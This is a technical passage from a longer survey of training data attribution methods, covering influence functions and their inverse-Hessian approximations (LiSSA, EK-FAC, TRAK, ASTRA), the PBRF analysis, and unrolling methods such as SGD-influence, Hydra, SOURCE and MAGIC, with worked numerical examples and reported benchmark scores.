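Fortunately, the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Since the Hessian is symmetric, one can compute *H*⁻¹∇*f*(*q*, *θ*) once per query and then take its dot product with every training gradient. Software can also multiply a Hessian by a vector without ever storing the matrix. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, builds the inverse from such products. For a single parameter with curvature *a*, it computes

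1/*a* = *s* ( 1 + (1 − *sa*) + (1 − *sa*)² + … )

where *s* is a small step size. The sum converges slowly when *a* is small. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, LiSSA often needs thousands of products for an accurate answer, each at least as expensive as a gradient.

Networks also stop training at points where the curvature is negative in some directions, so they are not at the minimum that the derivation assumes. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which attributes the outputs of vision-language models, the iterative solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and the influence estimates changed with the number of iterations allowed.

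The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of a network's loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and the other from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the former:

*G* = (1/*N*) Σ *J*ᵢᵀ *H*ᵢ *J*ᵢ, summed over the training examples

Here *J*ᵢ contains the derivative of each output on example *i* with respect to each parameter, and *H*ᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Using *G* amounts to treating the network as linear around its current parameters. For the standard losses, *G* never has negative curvature, but its curvature can be zero in some directions.

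#### Damping

Damping makes the matrix invertible by adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then uses (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose the curvature is 10 in a steep direction and 0.001 in a flat one, and both gradients have a component of 1 in each. Without damping, the steep direction contributes 0.1 to the dot product and the flat one contributes 1,000. With λ = 1, they contribute 0.09 and 1.0, so damping mainly shrinks the contribution of the flat direction. With a very large λ, all directions count equally, and the method ranks examples by their plain gradient dot products.

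There is no standard value for the damping term λ. Bae, Lin and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁸ for their influence function baseline to stay close to TRAK, which uses no damping. In the 2022 study, Bae, Ng and colleagues used 10⁻³ for most models. Unrolling suggests a value based on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

#### EK-FAC

EK-FAC avoids the long iteration by giving the Gauss-Newton matrix a structure that is easy to invert. Its predecessor, K-FAC, makes two approximations. It ignores any curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the input activation on one side of the connection times the loss gradient on the other. K-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, so it can approximate the block as

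*G*(layer) ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*

where *A* holds the average products of pairs of activations and *S* the average products of pairs of output gradients. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block with 10¹² entries, but *A* and *S* together have only two million. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the large one.

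EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions (eigenvectors) but measures the curvature along each one from the data instead of multiplying the eigenvalues of *A* and *S*. For convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, the method needs two further assumptions about how activations and gradients vary across positions.

#### TRAK

TRAK shrinks the gradients before it computes any curvature. It multiplies each one by a random matrix that reduces it to *K* numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The scores for a query are then

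scores(*q*) = *φ*(*q*)ᵀ (*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹ *Φ*ᵀ *Q*

where *φ*(*q*) is the projected gradient of the query, *Φ* has one row for the projected gradient of each training example, and *Q* is a diagonal matrix that weights the examples. The *K* × *K* matrix *Φ*ᵀ*Φ* takes the place of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Bae, Lin and colleagues used a *K* of 20,480 for ResNet-9 and 4,096 for GPT-2.

TRAK can store the projected training gradients and reuse them for every query, which makes it attractive when there are many queries, but the projection adds randomness. In the same experiments, the ensemble version of TRAK averaged over ten networks, each trained on half the data.

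### What the formula estimates in a network

Even a perfect inverse would not make the assumptions true. To find out what the formula estimates when they fail, Bae, Ng and colleagues started from retraining without one example and changed the procedure step by step until it matched the influence function:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the initial ones (the warm-start gap).
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which has the same effect as damping (the proximity gap).
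3. Replace the training loss with an objective that the trained model already minimises (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one (the linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equation approximately, using LiSSA (the solver error).

A gap is a difference between two questions, and an error is a mistake in answering one of them. For each model, the researchers deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every stage for each deletion. They measured each gap and error as the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after the change.

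| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

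Output scales differ between tasks, so values can only be compared within a row. In every network, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. For the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs because it began to overfit, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the three.

#### The proximal Bregman response function

The procedure after the third change has a name, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters *θ* that minimise

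(1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) − (1/*N*) *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (λ/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖²

where *θ*ˢ are the trained parameters. *D*ᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on example *i*. It measures how far the loss rises above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output, and for half the squared error it is simply half the squared difference between the two outputs. The objective therefore keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, raises the loss on *z*, and penalises large changes to the parameters. The trained model is optimal for this objective when the weight on *z* is zero, whether or not it had converged on the original loss.

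Bae, Ng and colleagues then compared the estimated changes in test loss from influence functions with the results of each procedure on MNIST. The table gives Pearson correlations, except in the last column, which gives the Spearman correlation for the PBRF.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF | PBRF, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
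| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Influence functions match the PBRF well, though the rank correlations are lower. Their correlations with retraining are mostly indistinguishable from zero, since with only 20 deletions, chance can produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. The correlation of 0.45 for VGG13 probably comes from a few extreme values, because the rank correlation was −0.07. Retraining from scratch is also a noisy reference here, because the model was retrained only once for each deletion.

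In a further experiment, the researchers controlled for the extra training by subtracting the result of an equally long run that kept the example. This raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, a small regression dataset. The extra epochs therefore caused much of the apparent failure of influence functions to predict the results of continued training without the example.

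The size of each part also depends on the settings. In perceptrons trained on a tenth of MNIST, greater width reduced the linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. This matters for the LDS, which usually removes half of the data, far more than the single deletions in the tables.

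Bae, Ng and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard for influence functions, arguing that most uses of these functions do not need exact retraining. They gave 10% of a small MNIST training set random labels and inspected the examples that the PBRF ranked highest. Checking the top 20% of the data found over 80% of the wrong labels. But finding wrong labels is weak evidence of counterfactual accuracy, and someone who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know the effect of retraining. Agreement with the PBRF is therefore a good test of whether an influence function calculation is correct, but it does not replace the LDS.

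### The dispute over fragility

The breakdown was partly a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). That paper compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found that the agreement depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method for inverting the Hessian and the test example. It concluded that the estimates are often "fragile" and "erroneous".

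Bae, Ng and colleagues agree that influence functions often fail to predict retraining and that weight decay helps, since it makes the loss closer to convex, but they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. They mainly object to the word "fragile", because the estimates were consistently close to the PBRF. Epifano and colleagues questioned the reference itself, after the test loss jumped while they continued training a network to validate its influence estimates.

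Both replies weaken the case that the calculation is unreliable, but neither shows that it predicts the results of retraining. The LDS is a fairer test than these early comparisons with single removals. In Bae, Lin and colleagues' tests on FashionMNIST, influence functions had an LDS of 0.30 with one model and 0.45 when averaged over ten. Both scores are well below perfect, but they are also well above chance, so the estimates do contain information about the results of retraining.

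### Errors in the inverse and errors in the formula

Those scores used EK-FAC, so an inaccurate inverse could account for some of the shortfall. The solver errors in the breakdown do not rule this out, because they came from LiSSA, run for 5,000 or more steps in most experiments. EK-FAC relies on an approximation whose error cannot be reduced by more computation.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, separate the two kinds of error by improving the inverse and leaving the formula alone. Their algorithm, ASTRA, starts with EK-FAC's answer and repeatedly corrects it:

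new answer = old answer + *s* (*P* + λ̃*I*)⁻¹ ( ∇*f* − (*G* + λ*I*) × old answer )

Here *P* is the EK-FAC approximation of *G*, λ̃ is the damping for *P*, and *s* is a step size. The last bracket is the residual, which measures how far the previous estimate is from solving the equation. ASTRA computes the residual with the actual Gauss-Newton matrix, sampled in small batches, and uses EK-FAC only to turn it into a correction.

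Suppose a model has one parameter with a curvature of 2, but EK-FAC estimates it as 4. For a query gradient of 1 and no damping, the right answer is 1/2 = 0.5, and EK-FAC gives 1/4 = 0.25. The residual is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the correction is 0.5/4 = 0.125, which raises the answer to 0.375. The next step raises it to 0.4375. The error halves with each step, even though the curvature estimate stays at 4.

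ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The researchers compared it with EK-FAC on image, regression and language tasks, using 100 random halves of the training data and the same damping for both methods. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. Influence functions computed with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged score was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC.

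Noise in the retrained networks lowers both scores to a similar degree, so it cannot explain that difference. A more likely cause is EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutional layers. Averaging over models also helped more with the better inverse. Averaging reduces random error, but it cannot remove EK-FAC's systematic error.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared how much error three approximations add to attribution: linearising the network, ignoring links between layers and using the Kronecker product. It used retraining on reduced datasets as the reference. More accurate curvature generally improved attribution, though the gains were smaller near convergence. The Kronecker product added the most error, and the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC removed only part of it.

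#### The importance of flat directions

Wang and colleagues also examined which directions in parameter space need an accurate inverse. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they grouped directions by curvature and computed influence scores using only the high-curvature ones. The LDS fell substantially, so the nearly flat directions carry much of the useful information. During the iterations, the solution converged first in the high-curvature directions, and the LDS kept rising as it converged in the flatter ones.

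This is a problem for LiSSA when it stops early. After *n* steps of size *s*, its answer is roughly what a full solution would give with additional damping of

1/(*sn*)

Stopping LiSSA after 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the damping, which is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁴ that the researchers chose for this experiment. The extra damping mostly suppresses the flat directions and pushes the scores towards plain gradient dot products. Some published comparisons have found LiSSA-based influence functions no better than such dot products, or worse, and stopping the iterations too early may be part of the reason.

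A better inverse cannot close the warm-start or non-convergence gap. Even with ASTRA, an influence function uses only the final parameters, so its scores don't reflect how training reached them. Wang and colleagues also used ASTRA to improve the inverse in SOURCE, which does account for the training path.

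## Making predictions by unrolling the training run

Unrolling differentiates through the steps of the training run, so two runs that end at the same parameters can get different scores if their learning rates or batch orders differed.

### Carrying a nudge to the end of the run

Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using a small batch of examples at a time. With learning rate *η* and batch size *B*, step *k* is

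*θ*ₖ₊₁ = *θ*ₖ − (*η*ₖ/*B*) Σ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*, *θ*ₖ), summed over the examples in the batch

As in the previous section, ε changes the weight of example *z*, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = −1 removes *z*. To find how the final parameters depend on ε, follow one appearance of *z* through the run:

1. At the step that uses *z*, a small increase in ε moves the parameters by −(*η*ₖ/*B*) ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₖ) per unit of ε. This is the nudge.
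2. The next step starts from slightly different parameters, where the batch gradient differs by the Hessian times the nudge. The step therefore turns the nudge into (*I* − *ηH*) times the nudge. This matrix is the step's Jacobian, *J*, and *H* is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch.
3. Every later step multiplies the result by its own Jacobian.
4. Add up the results for every step that used *z*, and take the dot product with the gradient of the measurement at the end of the run.

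If step *t* is the last one, the prediction is

effect of *z* on *q* ≈ −Σ (*η*ₖ/*B*) ∇*f*(*q*)ᵀ *J*ₜ ⋯ *J*ₖ₊₂ *J*ₖ₊₁ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₖ), summed over the steps *k* that used *z*

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and 100 steps follow the nudge. In a direction with curvature 1, each step multiplies the nudge by 0.9, so about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the factor is 0.9999, and 99% of the nudge survives. So an example from early in the run can affect the final model mostly through flat directions, while one from the last few steps also affects it through steep directions. If the curvature is −1, the factor is 1.1, and the nudge grows almost 14,000-fold.

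This derivation keeps only two of the assumptions behind influence functions, that the loss has second derivatives and that the effect is close to linear in ε. Because of the second assumption, unrolling can also make inaccurate predictions when many examples are removed at once.

### Early methods and the memory problem

The Jacobian at each step depends on the parameters at that step, so evaluating the product after training requires the parameters from every step. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) stores them. Its counterfactual run uses the same initial parameters and batches as the original but omits the gradient of *z* wherever it would have appeared. The paper defines the SGD-influence of *z* as the resulting difference in parameters.

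To estimate its effect on a query, their algorithm starts with a vector *u*, the query's gradient at the final parameters, and goes back through the stored steps. At each step, it does two things:

- For every example in the batch, it subtracts (*η*/*B*) *u*ᵀ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) from the example's score (with the sign used here).
- It replaces *u* with *u* − *ηHu*, which carries the query's gradient back past that step.

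Differentiating the dot product of *u* and the batch gradient gives *Hu*. One backward pass scores every training example, but only for one query.

In the image experiments, training on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 64 took 625 steps per epoch, or 12,500 steps over 20 epochs. The full method stores the parameters at every step. A shorter version goes back through only the last epoch, which cuts storage to a twentieth. It was about as good as the full version at finding images whose removal improved the network. However, the main experiment removed those images only from the last epoch of retraining, which favors the shorter version. The shorter version also can't attribute anything to data that appeared only in an earlier stage of training.

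Hara and colleagues also proved bounds on the estimation error. For a strongly convex loss, later steps shrink both the true effect and the estimate, so the gap between them stays bounded. For a non-convex loss, their bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little about a long run. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest model they knew of on which exact unrolling had been used had 300,000 parameters.

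The matrix product can also run in the other direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, follow each training example forwards, updating its accumulated nudge *r* while the model trains:

new *r* = (*I* − *ηH*) *r* − (*η*/*B*) ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The last term appears only when the batch contains *z*. (Weight decay adds another term, omitted here.) This method doesn't require storing the training steps, and the final *r* for an example can be used for every query. But *r* has one entry per parameter, and each training example needs its own *r*. For a network with 176,122 parameters and 20,000 examples, storing these vectors already takes 14 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each example also needs its own Hessian product at every step.

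Chen and colleagues avoid those products by setting the Hessian to zero, which cut the time to track 20,000 examples through one epoch from about 49 hours to about three minutes. Without weight decay, *r* is then the sum of the example's gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate. The score is the dot product of this sum with the query's gradient. This makes Hydra very similar to TracIn, except that TracIn takes the query's gradient at each checkpoint rather than only at the end of training.

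Their proof that the resulting error is bounded is not very reassuring. With a constant learning rate, the bound is the largest allowed size of *r* multiplied by the ratio of the largest curvature to the weight decay. It is therefore useful only if the weight decay is larger than the curvature, which is unusual for a neural network. Their experiment on FashionMNIST is better evidence. They traced 500 examples through the training of a small network, and Hydra's ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from the version that keeps the Hessian, compared with 0.820 for influence functions. But this shows agreement with another estimate, not with retrained networks. When Bae and colleagues tested predictions of retraining on FashionMNIST, they found that an accurate Hessian was important.

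### Replacing the steps with segments

SOURCE keeps the Hessian but replaces the individual steps with averages over long stretches of training. Bae and colleagues derive it with four simplifications:

1. Average over the random choice of batches, with the initial parameters fixed. Since a batch holds *B* of the *N* examples, *z* appears in it *B*/*N* times on average.
2. Cut the run into a few segments.
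3. Within each segment, treat the gradients and Hessians as stationary, meaning that they fluctuate around fixed averages, and replace the learning rate with its average.
4. Treat the fluctuations at different steps, and the Jacobians of different segments, as independent, so that the average of a product is the product of the averages.

The last simplification ignores the correlation between Hessians at successive steps. The random batches are independent, but the parameters change little from one step to the next, so the Hessians are similar.

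The matrices now share the same directions, so one can work out each direction separately. Take a segment of *K* steps and a direction with curvature *σ*. Every step adds an equal nudge on average, and each later step multiplies the earlier nudges by 1 − *ησ*. The total is a geometric series:

*η* ( 1 + (1 − *ησ*) + (1 − *ησ*)² + … + (1 − *ησ*)ᴷ⁻¹ ) = ( 1 − (1 − *ησ*)ᴷ ) / *σ* ≈ ( 1 − exp(−*ηKσ*) ) / *σ*

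An influence function has 1/*σ* in the same place. For a single segment, both formulas include the factor of 1/*N*, and the only other difference is that unrolling averages the Hessian and the training gradient over the segment, while an influence function computes them at the final model.

The series is the one LiSSA uses to invert the Hessian, cut off after *K* terms. The cut-off introduces an error in LiSSA, which aims for the full inverse, but it is correct in SOURCE because training stopped after *K* steps. Hara and colleagues had already noticed that solving for an influence function with stochastic gradient descent uses the same kind of matrix product as unrolling. The influence function calculation, however, takes every Hessian from the final model.

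### Steep and flat directions

Suppose a segment has 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so *ηK* is 10. The table shows how strongly each method responds to a training gradient of 1 in each of three directions. The last column shows the response with the Hessian set to zero, as in Hydra.

| Curvature | SOURCE | Influence function, undamped | Influence function, damping of 0.1 | No Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
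| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 | 10 |

In the steep direction, 100 steps are enough for the parameters to settle at their new minimum, so the predictions of SOURCE and the undamped influence function agree. In the flat direction, the minimum moves by 1,000 units, but the parameters would take 10,000 steps at this learning rate to cover 63% of that distance. After 100 steps they have covered about 1% of it, while the undamped influence function predicts that they move the full 1,000 units.

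This can change the ranking of examples. If the query's gradient is also 1 in every direction, an undamped influence function makes the flat direction 1,000 times as important as the steep one, while SOURCE makes it about ten times as important. Leaving out the Hessian instead overstates the steep direction tenfold, though it gets the flat one almost right.

#### The damping that training implies

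The damped column uses a damping term of 1/(*ηK*), which is 0.1 here. It closely matches SOURCE at both extremes of curvature, and in between the two differ by a factor of at most 1.3. One SOURCE segment is therefore close to a damped influence function whose damping term is calculated from the training settings instead of being tuned by trial and error. The shorter the run or the lower the learning rate, the stronger the damping.

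By this standard, the damping term of 10⁻⁸ that Bae and colleagues used in their influence function baseline was very small. On FashionMNIST, they trained on about 6,000 images in batches of 64 for 20 epochs, or roughly 1,900 steps, with a learning rate of 0.03. This makes *ηK* about 56 and the implied damping about 0.018. They also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and which SOURCE accounts for by dividing the learning rate by one minus the momentum. With the common momentum value of 0.9, the implied damping would be about 0.0018, still 180,000 times the baseline's. Some of SOURCE's advantage over that baseline could therefore come from better damping rather than from knowledge of the training path. Adding a baseline with damping of 1/(*ηK*) would show how much.

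### What a second stage does to the first

Many models train in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Suppose a second stage follows the one in the table, with new data but the same curvatures, learning rate and number of steps. In a direction with curvature *σ*, SOURCE multiplies the first-stage effect by exp(−*ηKσ*), which approximates the product of the second stage's Jacobians in that direction. For curvatures of 1 and 0.001, the factors are exp(−10) ≈ 0.00005 and exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

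| Curvature | First-stage example, after stage one | First-stage example, after stage two | Second-stage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.85 | 9.95 |

The second stage erases almost all of the effect of the first stage's data in the steep direction and almost none of it in the flat one. This is a simple picture of catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned from earlier data. Influence functions omit this factor. The usual workaround is to pool the data from both stages, but this assumes that the final model is optimal for all of it.

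If the second stage uses the same data as the first, the two contributions add up. In the flat direction, the total is 9.95 + 9.85 = 19.80, which is what the formula gives for a single segment with *ηK* = 20. Splitting a stationary run into segments therefore makes no difference. More segments help only when the data, gradients or curvature change during training, which is usually the case. In the experiments, three segments usually did better than one.

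### SOURCE in a real network

For most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints, two for each of three segments. They approximated each segment's average Hessian with EK-FAC, which represents the matrix as a set of directions and the curvature *σ* along each. SOURCE then only has to apply the two functions, (1 − exp(−*ηKσ*))/*σ* and exp(−*ηKσ*), to each curvature. EK-FAC also rules out negative curvature. With the full Hessian and *ηK* = 10, a direction with a curvature of −1 would multiply earlier effects by exp(10), or about 22,000.

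Optimisers such as Adam need a further adjustment because they rescale the step for each parameter. If *P* is the matrix of these scales, each Jacobian becomes *I* − *ηPH*. The implied damping is then 1/(*ηK*) divided by the scale of each parameter, so parameters that Adam moves in small steps get more damping. EK-FAC does not combine easily with *P*, so for models trained with a version of Adam, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers compute the exponential from a cruder, diagonal approximation of the Hessian but still use EK-FAC for the inverse.

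SOURCE repeats the influence function computation at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and computes the curvature and gradients only once per segment, or three times here, but it generally predicts less well. Both versions need saved checkpoints and a record of the learning rates, which someone studying a published model often doesn't have. Bae and colleagues also warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically while a large transformer pretrains, in which case a few segments would be too coarse.

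### MAGIC and the exact derivative

MAGIC computes the exact derivative for one training run, without the averages. Hara and colleagues had already worked out this derivative for plain stochastic gradient descent. Ilyas and Engstrom made it practical for much larger models, including a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. MAGIC also works with other optimisers because it differentiates the optimiser's whole state, which for Adam includes the parameters and running averages of the gradients and their squares.

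The algorithm goes through the run in reverse:

1. Differentiate the measurement with respect to the final state.
2. Load the state and the batch from the last step. Differentiate that one step to find how the weight of each example in the batch affected the measurement, and add the result to the example's score.
3. Differentiate the same step with respect to the state it started from. This gives the sensitivity of the measurement to the state one step earlier.
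4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training.

The sum of the scores over a group of examples predicts how much the measurement would fall without them, in the measurement's own units. MAGIC can therefore predict whether removing 50 examples would raise the loss by 0.1 or by 10, which a method that only ranks examples cannot do.

#### Replaying states instead of storing them

The reverse pass goes through the training states from last to first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that supplies the states in that order. Ordinary automatic differentiation would store the intermediate results of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small network trained on MNIST. Storing only the state at each step takes less memory, but still too much for a large model.

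REPLAY stores a few states and recreates the others by training again from the nearest earlier one. It splits the run into *k* segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, splits it into *k* smaller ones in the same way, and repeats this with the last of those until it holds *k* consecutive states. It differentiates through these states, deletes them, and moves to the stretch before them.

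For a run of *T* steps, this takes as many steps as 1 + log_*k*(*T*) training runs and stores about *k* log_*k*(*T*) states. With 1,024 steps, that means 11 training runs and about 20 states for *k* = 2, or three training runs and about 64 states for *k* = 32. Ilyas and Engstrom give the general requirement as *T* + *T* log *T* steps and log *T* memory, and report that in practice one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

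A replayed state has to match the original, or the derivative would belong to a different run. This is another reason to fix every source of randomness.

#### Making training smooth enough

Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of standard training procedures were often infinite, and unhelpful in general. They therefore devised a test of how smooth a training procedure is. They train the model once on the original data, once on data with a small random change, and once on data with twice that change. If the procedure is smooth, the second half of the change should push each parameter in the same direction as the first half. The test score is the average agreement between these directions, with more weight on the parameters that moved most, and ranges from −1 to 1.

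Standard procedures did badly on this test for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with small changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. The crucial modifications were to normalise each layer's values before the activation function instead of after it, and to scale down the network's final output. Width and batch size also mattered. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy.

But a developer can make these changes only before training. If a model that gave a dangerous answer was trained with a non-smooth procedure, MAGIC can explain only a smoother model trained on the same data.

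#### A fixed run with a gap in it

MAGIC and the SGD-influence of Hara and colleagues both remove an example by setting its weight to zero and leaving every batch otherwise unchanged. Deleting the example from the dataset and rerunning the training script would give a different result, even with the same seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that with a fixed batch size, a small change in dataset size can shift the steps at which the other examples appear. Training is also chaotic enough that a tiny change can send a run to a completely different region of parameter space. A derivative describes only small shifts around the original result, so it can't predict such a jump.

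For this reason, they prefer to predict how the distribution of outcomes over many seeds changes. After training data is removed, individual runs may end up in other regions while the distribution as a whole barely changes. Shifting each trained model slightly may then describe the new distribution well.

### Comparing the costs

The best method for a given budget depends mainly on the number of queries. The figures below are for a model the size of GPT-2, with 120 million parameters at four bytes each, trained for 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples. The storage figures leave out the optimiser's extra state and the curvature matrices, and the one for MAGIC assumes *k* = 10.

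| Method | What it has to keep | Storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-Influence | Parameters at every step | 4.8 terabytes | One backward pass through the run per query |
| Hydra | One vector per training example | 24 terabytes | One forward pass for all queries |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | 2.9 gigabytes | About six times an EK-FAC influence function |
| MAGIC | About 40 states at a time | 19 gigabytes | Three to five trainings per query |

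For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work across queries, so their running time hardly rises as queries are added, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. MAGIC therefore loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Scoring 2,000 queries with MAGIC would take about three weeks on that processor and as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, several times the 2,000 runs that Bae and colleagues needed to measure the CIFAR-10 outcomes directly. MAGIC is most useful to a developer with one or two important outputs to explain.

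If the developer instead wants to know how one group of examples affects every query, the forward recursion is the better choice because it gives all these effects with only one extra vector, however long training lasts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it with the Hessian included.

### Influence functions as the limit of long training

In the table of steep and flat directions, SOURCE's response approaches 1/*σ* as *ηK* grows, so with enough training it becomes an undamped influence function. That argument depends on SOURCE's simplifications. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for exact unrolling, without assuming that the loss is convex or has only one minimum. If a run of stochastic gradient descent approaches a set of local minima, the unrolled derivative approaches

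influence function at a local minimum + a part in directions of zero curvature

The influence function here uses the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the curvature in directions where it is nonzero and ignores the other directions. The second part depends on the history of the run and may never converge.

The theorem assumes that each batch is an independent random draw. It also has six numbered conditions:

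1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded, and neither changes abruptly as the parameters change.
2. The learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The parameters and the unrolled derivative stay bounded during training.
4. At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a direction of zero curvature.
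5. The curvatures at these minima are either exactly zero or larger than some fixed positive number.
6. Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps converges quickly and uniformly.

The run must also approach local minima rather than saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Near a saddle point, even the smallest change in the data can determine which direction the parameters move, so the derivative grows without limit.

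The fourth condition is necessary because nothing shrinks a nudge in a direction of zero curvature, so if the example kept pushing in such a direction, its effect would build up forever. The condition holds automatically for directions that come from symmetries of the network, such as scaling up one layer and down the next, because moving along them does not change the loss on any example. The researchers consider the sixth condition the most substantial, though still much weaker than strong convexity.

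The theorem explains how influence functions can be meaningful for a network with many minima, but training can take an extremely large number of steps to get close to its limit. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the response gets close to 1/*σ* only after the learning rates add up to well over 1,000. A learning rate of 0.1/*k*⁰·⁶ at step *k* satisfies the second condition, but takes about a billion steps to add up to 1,000. A constant learning rate adds up much faster but violates the condition. For realistic runs, the damped influence function probably better approximates what unrolling would give in the flat directions.

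The theorem also compares two derivatives without showing that either predicts the effect of actually removing an example, which could lead training to a different minimum. For generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the zero-curvature part is always zero, and unrolling converges exactly to the influence function.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the result for a regression task on the Concrete dataset by comparing the two methods' predictions as training went on. The correlation rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measurement had almost no component in directions of zero curvature, so the part that influence functions leave out barely affected the predictions.

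## Comparing the methods where influence functions are weakest

Influence functions assume a model is at the minimum of its loss, so they should work best on a network trained almost to convergence and do worse than unrolling when training stops early or moves on to new data. Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other methods in all three situations.

### A network close to convergence

In the easiest case, they trained a small perceptron on about 6,000 FashionMNIST images for 20 epochs and computed the LDS on random halves of the data. Each method's scores came from either one training run or an average over ten runs.

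| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Comparison of 512 retrained models | – | 0.11 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 either way, so SOURCE's lead over influence functions is not due to chance in which subsets were sampled. The lead shrinks from 0.16 with one model to 0.08 with ten, because influence scores vary more between training runs and so gain more from averaging. The ensemble formula from Vary and colleagues gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 1.6 for influence functions and 0.4 for SOURCE. With unlimited models, it predicts scores of about 0.48 for influence functions and 0.54 for SOURCE. About two-thirds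 of SOURCE's single-model lead therefore seems to come from steadier scores, and the rest from errors that averaging cannot remove.

SOURCE with one training run (0.46) did as well as influence functions with ten (0.45). SOURCE takes about six times the computation of influence functions on a single run, while the ten-run ensemble takes ten times that computation and needs nine extra training runs. If a developer saved checkpoints, SOURCE therefore reaches that accuracy with less computation.

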